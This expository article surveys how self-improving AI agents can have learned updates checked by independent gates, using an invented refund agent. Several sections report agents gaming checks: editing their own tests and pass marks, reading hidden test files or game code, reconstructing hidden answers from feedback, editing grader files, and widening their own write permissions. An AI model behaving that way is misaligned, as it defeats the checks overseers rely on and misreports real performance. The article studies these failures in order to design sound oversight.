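# Independent re-verification of learned updates and trust between agent subsystems

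## What is released, checked and adopted

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly reading its surroundings, taking an action such as a database query or a payment, and looking at the result. The software around the model is called the harness, and it includes standing instructions, tools, stored memory and rules about when to stop. In many agents only people change the harness, but in others a component of the agent reviews the record of past work, finds something to improve, and changes the harness the agent will use next time.

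A learned update is a lasting change that an agent derives from experience. The most familiar kind changes weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes PEAR, a system that retrains a 27-billion-parameter model on rewards for its own successes in simulation. PEAR raised the model's success rate on one robot benchmark from 1.6% to 74.4%. An update can also change a threshold, a single number at which behaviour switches, such as the score a refund request needs before an agent pays it without asking anyone. A prompt update rewrites standing instructions. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes itself new operating rules after a failure. A memory entry can be as small as a note that a certain drawer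 was locked. A skill is a reusable procedure, often code that the agent writes after a failed attempt and calls again later.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) rates the typical risk of such changes as low to moderate for memory, moderate for skills, moderate to high for prompts, and high for weights. The list doesn't include thresholds. Changing a threshold alters only one number, but what that number controls probably matters more than how much of the agent changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives changes to financial workflows as an example of high impact, and changing a refund threshold is one such change.

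A bad answer does its damage once, but a bad update can keep doing damage because it continues to affect what the agent does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) orders methods of self-improvement by how long their effects last: a revised answer disappears with the task, on-the-fly weight adjustments last a session, and changes to the harness or to skills accumulate indefinitely. An update can cause harm even if its content was sound at the start. "Approve, the parcel was lost" is a sensible note on one refund, but a general rule that lost parcels earn approval encourages people to claim falsely that their parcels were lost. The central point of *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is that ordinary information can become unsafe when an update makes it apply for longer, more widely or with more authority, so that "past events become future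 causes".

### The refund agent

The running example is an invented shop with an agent that handles refund requests. The agent gives each request a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for requests that look more legitimate. It approves the refund itself if the score is 0.80 or above, and otherwise sends the request to a member of staff.

The learner, the component that proposes updates, goes through past requests and finds that staff approved nearly all of those that scored between 0.72 and 0.80. It proposes lowering the threshold for automatic approval to 0.72. The proposed version, 0.72, is the candidate, and the version now in use, 0.80, is the incumbent. The proposal is reasonable but could be wrong, because staff may have checked things the score leaves out, such as a photograph of the broken item, and automatic approval would skip that check.

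The release gate consists of a test and a decision rule that an update must pass before it becomes available to any other component. The spending guard sits in front of the payment system and stops any automatic payment whose score is below the guard's own copy of the threshold. It is a receiving component, meaning a component other than the learner that may adopt a released update. While the guard's threshold stays at 0.80, a request that scores 0.75 waits for a person, regardless of what the learner proposed or whether the update passed the gate.

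### From proposal to rollback

The simplest way to run a self-changing agent is to let each new version take over as soon as it exists. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) calls this naive upgrade, and proposes admitting a version in a separate step from producing it and keeping its activation reversible. The two-check design does the same and adds a second check at the receiving component. The design's steps are propose, freeze, backtest, release, re-derive, adopt, watch and undo. Lonkar's framework is closely related and has four states for an update (candidate, audit-passed, canary, committed), but no step in which a second component re-derives the result. Lonkar tested it only in a statistical simulation.

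The learner proposes updates and may use any evidence it has. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a harness for robot agents, each proposal comes with a manifest that names the component it affects, the records that prompted it, the effect it should have and the version to go back to. The refund learner's manifest would name the approval threshold, the past requests between 0.72 and 0.80, fewer requests for staff to read, and 0.80 as the value to go back to. The learner has no authority to apply its proposals, a principle that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states as "No component both proposes and applies."

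Next the gate freezes the candidate so that it can release only the version it tested. Lonkar requires this before anyone draws the test cases, and also requires the operator to fix the measures and margins in advance. Suppose 0.72 fails, and the learner sees which requests it failed on and proposes 0.74. Those requests helped to choose 0.74, so passing on them means little. The new candidate needs fresh test cases that played no part in making or choosing it.

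The gate then backtests the candidate by running it on recorded past cases and scoring what it would have done. For the threshold, the gate applies 0.72 to requests the learner never saw, picks out the extra ones the agent would have paid, and looks up how they turned out. Tayebati and colleagues built a working version for agent-written rules. Their gate replays up to three past failures of the kind that prompted the rule, and up to two sessions in which the agent did something well. The rule must raise its target score by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one of the failures, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more.

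In Tayebati and colleagues' experiments, this gate rejected 383 rules on replay evidence. Of those, 211 (55%) had improved results on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Five replayed sessions is little evidence, and Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that a difference near the margin can be due to chance.

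Whether the result is good enough to release is the gate's decision, under a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Dong and colleagues give a very plain one. Let $x_k$ be the part of the agent that may change, as it stands in development cycle $k$ (here, the threshold at 0.80). Let $x_{k+1}$ be the candidate, and $J(x)$ the agent's success rate with $x$ in place. The agent keeps the candidate only if

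$$J(x_{k+1}) \ge J(x_k).$$

The definition of $J$ matters more than the inequality, because $J$ counts success on later tasks that played no part in forming the change. On the tasks that produced the change, the same inequality would be much easier to satisfy and mean much less. A tie also passes under this condition, whereas *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires a verified gain. Under either rule, a pass in the two-check design only makes the value 0.72 available to the guard and does not yet change any payment.

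The spending guard re-derives the update. This means reaching the same update, or the same conclusion that it is sound, from evidence and methods the learner does not control. The guard could compute a threshold from its own payment ledger and check whether it is close to 0.72. Or it could use disputes and reversed payments to work out whether a threshold of 0.72 would keep losses within its limit. The guard does this even though the update has already passed the gate, because a change that helps one component can hurt another. In one robot system that Dong and colleagues review, a lighter agent was less successful with a strong agent's first playbook than with no playbook.

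If the check confirms the numbers, the guard adopts 0.72, starting with a small share of requests. Only the guard can make that decision. Monitoring then relies on live outcomes, and bad refund outcomes may take weeks to appear as disputes. Lonkar asks for pass criteria set before the trial, an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop the trial. The candidate must also not change itself during the trial, because it would then differ from the version that passed the test.

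When the holder of that authority calls for the change to be undone, 0.80 is restored in the guard and in the agent's approval step, but the money does not come back. Lonkar points out that rollback restores a configuration and cannot reverse what the agent has already done in the world, so a builder has to identify the irreversible actions before the trial starts. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note the same problem with robots in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, where going back to the old software does not repair an object the new software broke.

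### Checking an action and checking a lasting change

Safeguards for language models first checked whether a single response was acceptable. Once models could use tools, safeguards had to check whether a given action was authorised. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that safeguards for agents that change themselves should examine the change in stored state, and whether the agent stays safe when later work reuses the changed state.

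The spending guard normally checks individual actions. For each refund, it can look up whether the order exists, whether the amount matches and whether the score reaches the threshold. If the shop lowers the threshold by mistake, every bad refund with a score of 0.75 passes, because the guard compares the score with the wrong threshold. Checking individual payments more carefully will mostly not catch this. Somebody has to examine the threshold itself against the whole range of requests it will let through.

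The evidence needed also differs. Facts about one request are often enough to check one payment, but checking a lasting change requires comparing two versions over many cases, including cases that nobody had in mind when they made the change, since the 211 damaging rules above each did what their author intended.

A subsystem can also hold an update without acting on it. Chen, Feng and colleagues use "activation authority" for a stored item's right to influence a later decision, which they separate from permission to store the item. In their view, evidence that an update worked somewhere shows that it is useful but does not give permission to reuse it more broadly. So the guard can store 0.72 and the gate's approval while still using 0.80.

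### How agents keep changes today

Self-changing agents are now common, at least in research. Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, and 74% appeared in 2026. The collection leans towards recent work, but the subset they use to measure growth still rose from fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Commercial use is harder to count because outsiders see only what companies publish.

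The checks on what to keep are often weak. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a common one, the greedy gate, which accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed validation set, the same cases every round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what such a rule does when no candidate is any better than the starting version and only noise separates the scores. After $N$ proposals the expected number of acceptances is

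$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i},$$

because the newest of $i$ equally good versions has a one-in-$i$ chance of the highest score so far. That comes to 2.9 acceptances for 25 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. An agent could log half a dozen improvements and be exactly as good as when it started. The calculation assumes independent errors, and errors on a shared set of cases tend to correlate, so it is a benchmark more than a forecast for any real agent.

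Chen, Zhu and Zheng also reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% report a test on tasks not used to select changes. In a smaller random sample coded by a human, the share was 45%. This is probably the better guide, because an AI assistant did the first pass on the full set and made considerably more errors than the human coder. Some studies may also have run such a test without reporting it.

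Dong and colleagues record which check, or gate, each robot system in their comparison applies before keeping a change. Of the 29 systems that revise memory, tools or the improvement process, eight have no gate, four require only that the new version runs, and three check that nothing got worse. Of 18 systems that retrain a robot's policy (the network that turns what the robot senses into movement), 16 keep the new weights with no gate.

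HexaShell, one of the four systems that check only whether the new version runs, still led a robot simulation leaderboard on 1 December 2026 with 87.52% success, but its rank does not show how much the gate contributed. An experiment that Dong and colleagues review better isolates the gate's effect, because it varied only the rule for accepting changes and kept the component that proposed them fixed. Success on held-out tasks rose when each candidate had to beat the current version, but not when every change was accepted.

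## Keep the release test out of the learner's control

A release gate can apply a strict rule and still pass bad updates if the learner chooses the cases or the pass mark. Suppose the refund learner writes the test for its own proposal of 0.72. It picks the kinds of cases it already handles well, such as lost parcels with a courier's report. The first run gets 93% right, below the pass mark of 95%, so the learner lowers the pass mark to 90%. It also counts an automatic approval as correct whenever staff approved the same request. If staff approved only after looking at a photograph, the test repeats the proposal's mistake and can't reveal it.

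None of this requires an intent to cheat. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* that an agent able to edit both its policy and its tests has a built-in conflict of interest, because using easier cases or a lower passing threshold is often the simplest way to pass.

The shared mistake is the hardest of these to spot, and research on software testing has measured it best. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and had the models write tests for them. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% when the model wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation.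 Once a model saw the code, having the description as well made almost no difference. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or self-checking produced more tests but didn't close the gap.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect with real bugs from Java projects. When models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests endorsed the bug and 2.98% caught it. When they saw the repaired code, 0.46% endorsed the bug and 8.51% caught it. The repaired code isn't available in practice, so 8.51% is more of an upper limit than a target. A more realistic remedy was to have the model describe what the code should do and then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This raised the share of tests that caught the bug to 4.50%, but most of the gain disappeared if the buggy code stayed in view. Using better models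 doesn't seem to solve the problem, since those that wrote the best tests from repaired code tended to be the ones that buggy code misled most. For the refund agent, whoever writes the test should work from the shop's refund policy and shouldn't see the learner's argument for 0.72.

### Ten rounds of self-graded games

Guo and colleagues' experiment builds on a method from Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), in which a coding agent improves a game-playing program by editing its code rather than training a neural network. Weng's agent raised the program's Breakout score from 387 to the maximum of 864. The agent saw real game scores and video replays throughout. Weng also warns that a program can learn to exploit a test that is too narrow.

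Guo and colleagues had seven language models each work on five Atari games for ten rounds. In every round, the model could edit both the game-playing program and its tests, which returned a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured real performance separately and hid the results from the model. They ran each program for 30 complete games under conditions the model couldn't observe, such as a controller that sometimes repeats the previous move.

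All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs had a self-score of 1.00 in every game, including Seaquest, where the program scored 0 and random play scores 68.4. Six of the 15 failures fell short by only 0.3 points, scoring Pong's minimum of −21.0 against −20.7 for random play. The published self-scores average 0.93 for the 15 programs below random play and 0.92 for the other 20, so they didn't help tell good programs from bad ones.

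Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one but lost it through later edits. The second failure matters more for an agent already in use. In one unprotected Breakout run, real performance reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00.

Guo and colleagues also tried stricter rules for the self-written tests. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stronger, and another required the program to beat a trivial opponent. On Breakout, four of the six models in this comparison did worse under either rule than with no protection. An agent can write harder tests for the wrong situations, and beating a trivial opponent doesn't show that the new program is as good as the old one.

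### The sealed audit

Their remedy, SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), leaves the agent free to write tests for its own use and adds a test that the agent can neither write nor see. One round works like this:

1. The agent submits a candidate program and candidate tests. The harness checks that they are valid.
2. The harness runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, which plays no part in the decision.
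3. The harness plays hidden games with the incumbent and with the candidate, and obtains an audit score for each: $b$ for the incumbent and $c$ for the candidate.
4. The harness accepts the candidate if $c \ge b - \delta$, where $\delta = \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|)$ is the allowed loss. With $b = 14$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\delta_{\min} = 1$, for example, the allowed loss is 1.4 and the candidate needs 12.6.
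5. After a rejection, both the old program and the old tests stay in place. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected the candidate.

The rule blocks clear losses but doesn't require a gain. The audit games are separate from the games that measure real performance, so the final measurement never influences which program survives.

The table gives real Breakout scores after the last round, as the mean of three runs plus or minus half the range. The self-test gate uses the agent's own tests but keeps the old program and tests after a rejection. In the last column, the agent saw the audit's numerical scores.

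| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
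| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The sealed audit had the best or tied-best mean for every model. Doubao's mean was 35.1 with the scores sealed and 12.7 with them revealed. This is the most striking result in the table but also one of the least reliable, because the three sealed runs had a range of 52, which means at least one scored below 18. Still, revealing the scores never helped any model, and a plausible explanation is that a visible audit score gives the agent a new number to optimise.

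These conditions didn't all use the same number of proposals, so extra attempts could have helped the sealed audit. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on four models with equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. All three reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents then lost 6.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for the two gates. So most of the improvement came from being able to reject a candidate and keep the incumbent, and the final score was only 1.5 points higher with the hidden test than with the self-written one. The sealed audit probably has an advantage over a self-test gate, but these experiments don't show how large it is.

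Across 12 further comparisons on three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine and slightly lowered it in one. The other two were ties at Pong's minimum score, where there were no gains to protect.

### A limit on self-produced evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a gate may fail however cleverly it uses the learner's own evidence. Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of that evidence when the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. A gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set $A$. Its false-rejection rate is $\alpha = 1 - P_+(A)$ and its false-acceptance rate is $\beta = P_-(A)$, so

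$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - [P_+(A) - P_-(A)] \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality holds because the difference in brackets cannot exceed this distance for any $A$.

Suppose the refund learner's own test passes 95% of sound thresholds and 85% of harmful ones, and the gate receives only the pass or fail result. The distance is 0.10, so the gate's two error rates must add up to at least 0.90. If the gate accepts every threshold that passes, it wrongly rejects 5% of sound thresholds and accepts 85% of harmful ones. If it rejects everything, it accepts no harmful thresholds but also no sound ones. Under any rule, at least one error rate is 45% or more. If we add a sealed test that passes 95% of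 sound thresholds and 20% of harmful ones, a gate that follows it has error rates of 5% and 20%.

The inequality applies to any evidence, including a sealed audit, which helps only as far as its scores differ between good and bad updates. Self-written tests could still be useful, because if they caught most harmful changes, the distance would be large and the limit would hardly matter. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality doesn't show that SEAL is the only remedy or the smallest one that works.

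The audit used a limited sample of hidden games, and in one of their longer runs it ranked two versions of the agent in the wrong order. When the harness accepted the second version, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The harness then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. These rejections prevented further losses but also kept the agent at 13.8, below the 17.6 it had already reached.

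A larger sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a gate can measure performance under a time limit without error and still accept a series of harmful updates. For example, an agent might be able to solve 20 tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update then brings one task within the limit and leaves the agent unable to solve another. After ten updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve with no time limit has fallen from 20 to 10.

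### What the learner may read and write

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as a set of tasks and a scoring criterion that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. For the refund agent, that leads to roughly these permissions:

| Item | Learner may read | Learner may write |
|---|---|---|
| Its proposal, manifest and own tests | yes | yes |
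| Past requests set aside for learning | yes | no |
| Held-out requests and their outcomes | no | no |
| Scoring code, pass mark and allowed loss | no | no |
| Gate results | accept or reject only | no |
| Its own permissions and the guard's threshold | yes | no |

The ban on writing has to cover indirect routes. Once the guard uses 0.72, the agent approves requests that staff used to see. If the gate later treats "approved" as the correct outcome, the learner's earlier proposal will have determined the answers for the next test. The gate should take outcomes from another source, such as disputes or staff reviews.

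Permissions need the same protection as the test. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes a user's request for a new file in the home directory, which was off limits to the agent. The agent put the directory on its own list of writable locations and then carried out the request. The fix was to let the agent change settings that grant abilities but never those that set its limits.

Read access to the test is easier to overlook. Some systems give the learner the test's source code by default. In CORAL, a program-improvement system that *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) examines, every agent's workspace contains a link to it. An agent can also come across such code by accident. *Kepler* (2026) describes an agent that explored its directory, read all 2,172 lines of the game it was playing, and scored a perfect 100 without working out how the game behaved. The developers voided the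 run and moved the files, but the agent's tools could still have reached them.

A learner may still be able to read hidden test files if the gate runs code that the learner wrote. In one task in *AgentDiscover* (2026), the agent couldn't open the private data, but the program it submitted ran where the data was readable. Reading the file raised the programs' score from 0.25 to 0.44. A blocklist of forbidden words didn't stop this, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces. A bare threshold is safer to test than a learned skill because it is only a number and can't open files.

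Detailed feedback can also leak the answers. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes an agent that received its error on each hidden case and reconstructed the hidden values over more than 400 submissions. The benchmark's builders then made the feedback less detailed and limited the number of submissions. The problem was milder in *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), where the gap between validation and held-out accuracy grew from 2.0 to 3.2 points as the learner saw richer feedback. The harness in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* extracts only an overall pass rate from the held-out cases, which is still more information than SEAL's single accept or reject.

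*EvoSkill v2* (2026) goes further by running the learner on a separate machine that receives only training material. The system fixes the split between training and test cases before the learner writes its first skill. Neither measure fixes a bad test. An earlier version found a defect in a benchmark's scoring code and wrote a skill to exploit it, so users of the newer version, who supply the scoring code themselves, should check it before the run.

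### Enforcing the rules whatever the learner learns

An instruction not to touch the test depends on the learner following it, and the learner keeps changing. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that doesn't rely on the learner's compliance. At start-up, the system computes a digest, a short fingerprint, of a fixed statement of what the agent may do. A monitor outside the learner then checks every action against that statement. It classifies actions by their effect, so an edit to a test file counts as tampering with the test even if the agent labels it "update value". The learned parts may propose anything, but they can't write to the statement, the monitor's code or the store of operator signatures. The operator must sign any increase in the agent's authority, but not a reduction.

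Under these conditions, Qin and colleagues prove that over $n$ checks

$$\Pr[\text{some executed action exceeds the agent's authority}] \le \delta_A(n) + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

The first term is the chance that the monitor misjudges an action's effect, the second is the chance that an action bypasses the monitor through a software flaw, and the third is the chance that somebody substitutes a different statement with the same digest. No term depends on what the agent has learned, so a learner that concludes editing tests is fine will just be refused more often.

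The experiments tested the monitor on two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were given programming tasks and repeatedly told that the code was still failing. On the hardest task, without the monitor, each model tried to edit the file that graded it in all 12 runs. None of these edits produced a pass, so they show a tendency to tamper more than successful cheating. With the monitor in place, no forbidden edit went through.

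The strength of the guarantee depends on the monitor. Qin and colleagues tested four versions with 32 disguised attempts to reach forbidden files. A blocklist of names let 75% through, a monitor that worked out the file path in advance let 25% through, and one that traced which file the program actually opened let none through. The tracing monitor detects only files opened within the same process, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable monitor for arbitrary commands is impossible in general. A builder can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the learner a narrower interface. The refund learner can propose a threshold through a form that accepts a number between 0 and 1 and a short manifest, so it doesn't need a command line.

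A release test that never changes can become too easy or miss new kinds of failure. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve alongside the agents. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period, and a challenger replaces it only by scoring higher on held-out cases with objective or human labels. The system then discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator. With an evolving code reviewer added to the usual tests, the system's coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one from a search with fixed evaluators.

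This loosens the rule less than it might seem to, because the scoring method and the labelled cases stay fixed. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that related systems with changing evaluators also check those evaluators against something external, such as a formal verifier or human judgment. The refund learner could likewise suggest a new test, but the shop should adopt it only if it identifies bad refunds better than the old one in cases that staff have investigated and the learner has never seen.

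## Backtest a frozen update on fresh cases

Even when the learner can't control the release test, the result depends on which cases the gate uses, what it measures and how many candidates were tested before. A sound test of 0.72 against 0.80 has six steps. They mostly follow Lonkar, with some bookkeeping from *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a method for accepting self-modifications on statistical evidence instead of formal proof.

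1. The gate freezes the candidate and the incumbent. Besides the two thresholds, this includes the model that scores the requests, because a score of 0.75 may mean something different after retraining.
2. The shop fixes the measures and margins. One measure has to improve: the share of requests that get the right decision on the same day. Another is protected: the share of requests that don't end in a refund the shop should have refused.
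3. The gate numbers the attempt and records it before anyone sees a result. Failed and interrupted attempts keep their numbers, and a restart doesn't reset the count.
4. The gate draws fresh cases.
5. It runs both versions on the same cases and subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's, case by case.
6. It releases the candidate only if the evidence supports a meaningful gain on the first measure and rules out too large a loss on the protected one.

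For each measure, let $L$ be a lower confidence bound on the average difference, a value that the true difference is unlikely to fall below. The last step then requires

$$L_{\text{same-day}} \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad L_{\text{protected}} \ge -\epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest gain worth having and $\epsilon$ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the test will tolerate. Lonkar measures the gain against the incumbent but the loss against a fixed earlier version, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed. For the shop's first update, both are 0.80.

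Suppose the shop sets $\delta$ at 0.02 and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, and investigates 1,000 fresh requests fully enough to know the right answer to each. Both thresholds give the right decision on the same day for 700 requests, and neither does for 246. Only the 0.72 threshold does for 50, and only the 0.80 threshold does for four. These 54 requests must all have scored between 0.72 and 0.80, because the two thresholds treat every other request alike. The gain from using 0.72 is 0.046, with a 95% lower bound of about 0.034, which is above $\delta$, so it passes. If the gate had compared the two success rates as if they came from separate sets of requests, the bound would have been about 0.013 and the gain would have failed. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others. On the protected measure, staff rightly refused the four requests, which would have been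 paid at 0.72. That is a loss of 0.004, or about 0.009 after allowing for chance, which is just within $\epsilon$.

A candidate can also fail without being bad. Lonkar recommends logging "inconclusive" separately from "rejected", although the incumbent stays in place either way. The gate may collect more cases after a near miss only if the plan provided for it or the test remains valid under repeated checks of the results. Otherwise, the gate could keep collecting cases until the candidate passed by chance.

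The gate should sample whole customers rather than individual requests. If one customer filed 40 of the 1,000 requests, those 40 carry less information than requests from 40 different customers. The shop should also handle rare, severe errors with a hard limit, because the protected measure is an average and a single fraudulent refund of €20,000 hardly changes it.

A pass applies only to the frozen update. Wu and colleagues distinguish evidence about one trained model from evidence about the procedure that trained it, and the same distinction applies to thresholds. If a threshold of 0.72 passes, that doesn't justify letting the learner recompute the threshold every month without a test.

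### What recorded cases leave out

A backtest replays the agent's decisions but can't show what would have happened if they had been different. Staff handled every past request between 0.72 and 0.80, and when they refused one, the shop usually didn't find out whether the claim was honest. The full investigation in the example above avoids this problem, but few shops would pay for one in every test.

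Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayment only from the applicants they accepted. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that testing a credit score on accepted applicants overstates its accuracy, because those applicants looked least risky. They had a sample of loans that a company had approved at random, which most lenders lack. Measured on this sample, the scores improved only modestly after training on guesses about how rejected applicants would have behaved. Correcting the evaluation was more promising, with an estimated 8% more profit when the lender used the corrected evaluation to choose its acceptance rate. This is close to the refund agent's problem, since choosing an acceptance rate amounts to choosing a threshold.

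Off-policy evaluation is the general name for estimating how a new decision rule would perform from records that an old rule produced. The basic method reweights the records. For case $x_i$, let $a_i$ be the action the old rule took and $r_i$ the result, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities with which each rule takes that action. The estimated value of the new rule is

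$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Suppose the old agent had paid a random 10% of the requests between 0.72 and 0.80 and sent the rest to staff. The new rule would pay all of them, so each paid request gets a weight of 10 because it represents itself and nine requests that went to staff. The requests sent to staff get a weight of 0.

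Weighting the records makes the estimate noisier. A common measure of this noise is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. If 100 of 1,000 records have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0, the effective sample size is 100. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses this measure to rank estimates in advance by how risky they are to rely on.

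The real refund agent never paid a request below 0.80, which is a worse problem than a noisy estimate. Every record in the band has the action "send to staff", which the new rule would never take, so every weight is 0 and the formula returns exactly zero. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that such an estimate has no variance, which a careless reader could mistake for precision. The method needs overlap, meaning that the old rule must have had some chance of taking any action the new rule would take. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that the usual fixes, such as trimming extreme weights, typically produce an estimate for a different population. They leave out the cases the old rule never tried, which are the only cases of interest for the refund agent.

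*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail badly when the old rule involved no randomness. A partial solution is to use cases close to the old cut-off, which *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) identifies as the informative ones when a fixed rule separates two actions. The shop could compare requests that scored 0.795 with requests that scored 0.805, which are probably much alike except that staff saw only the first group. It would learn a good deal about a threshold of 0.79 but not much about 0.72.

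The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts results, and is unbiased if either is correct. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that it is hard to use in lending because nobody sees results for rejected applicants, so the model has little to learn from. These methods also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the old decision and its result, as *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) notes of the standard literature. The refund staff looked at photographs that the score leaves out, and weights based on the score alone can't correct for that. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate difficulty in addition to the missing outcomes.

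The shop would therefore do better to create the missing evidence before it needs it. It could automatically pay a random 5% of small requests between 0.72 and 0.80, record that probability, and accept some bad refunds. It has to make the random choice before anyone looks at the photograph. A few months of such records would probably be more useful than any estimator applied to records without randomness.

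### When the update changes the cases

Paying a refund can also change what the customer does next. Someone who gets an immediate refund after falsely reporting a parcel lost may make another false claim next month. If the records include random payments, off-policy evaluation can capture some of this effect by treating each customer's history as one case and multiplying the weights of the decisions in it. With a 10% chance of payment each time, a customer whose three requests were all paid gets a weight of 1,000, and only about one in 1,000 customers with three requests would have such a history. The method is unbiased in principle, but after a few requests there are almost no matching histories left to average.

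Agents that take many steps per task run into this problem constantly. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the weights by training a simulator on old records and running the new agent inside it. This removes the noise from the weights, but the result then depends on how well the simulator predicts the world's response to behaviour that may be rare in the records.

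Neither method accounts well for customers changing their behavior when they learn about the new rule. Customers who hear that the shop now pays weak claims without a check may file more of them, and people who never claimed before may start. A random 5% trial wouldn't reveal this, because customers respond to the rule they expect, and most requests would still go to staff. Suppose 3% of requests between 0.72 and 0.80 are dishonest today and the share rises to 12% after the change. A backtest on today's requests would then show only a quarter of the later rate, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

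Research on this effect is called performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data in response to deploying a model. One line of work models that shift. If the shop knew how claims react to the threshold, it could predict the effect of 0.72 before using it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains this for candidate models in general. But the shop would have to learn that reaction from past threshold changes, and it has none if it has always used 0.80.

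Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, cites a proof by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining settles down if $s < c/\beta$. Here $s$ is how far the distribution of cases moves for each unit of change in the rule, $\beta$ is how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $c$ is the loss function's smallest curvature. In the refund agent, a lower threshold would bring more dishonest claims, which would justify raising the threshold again. These swings would shrink as long as customers react weakly enough, but the threshold where they stop isn't necessarily the best one.

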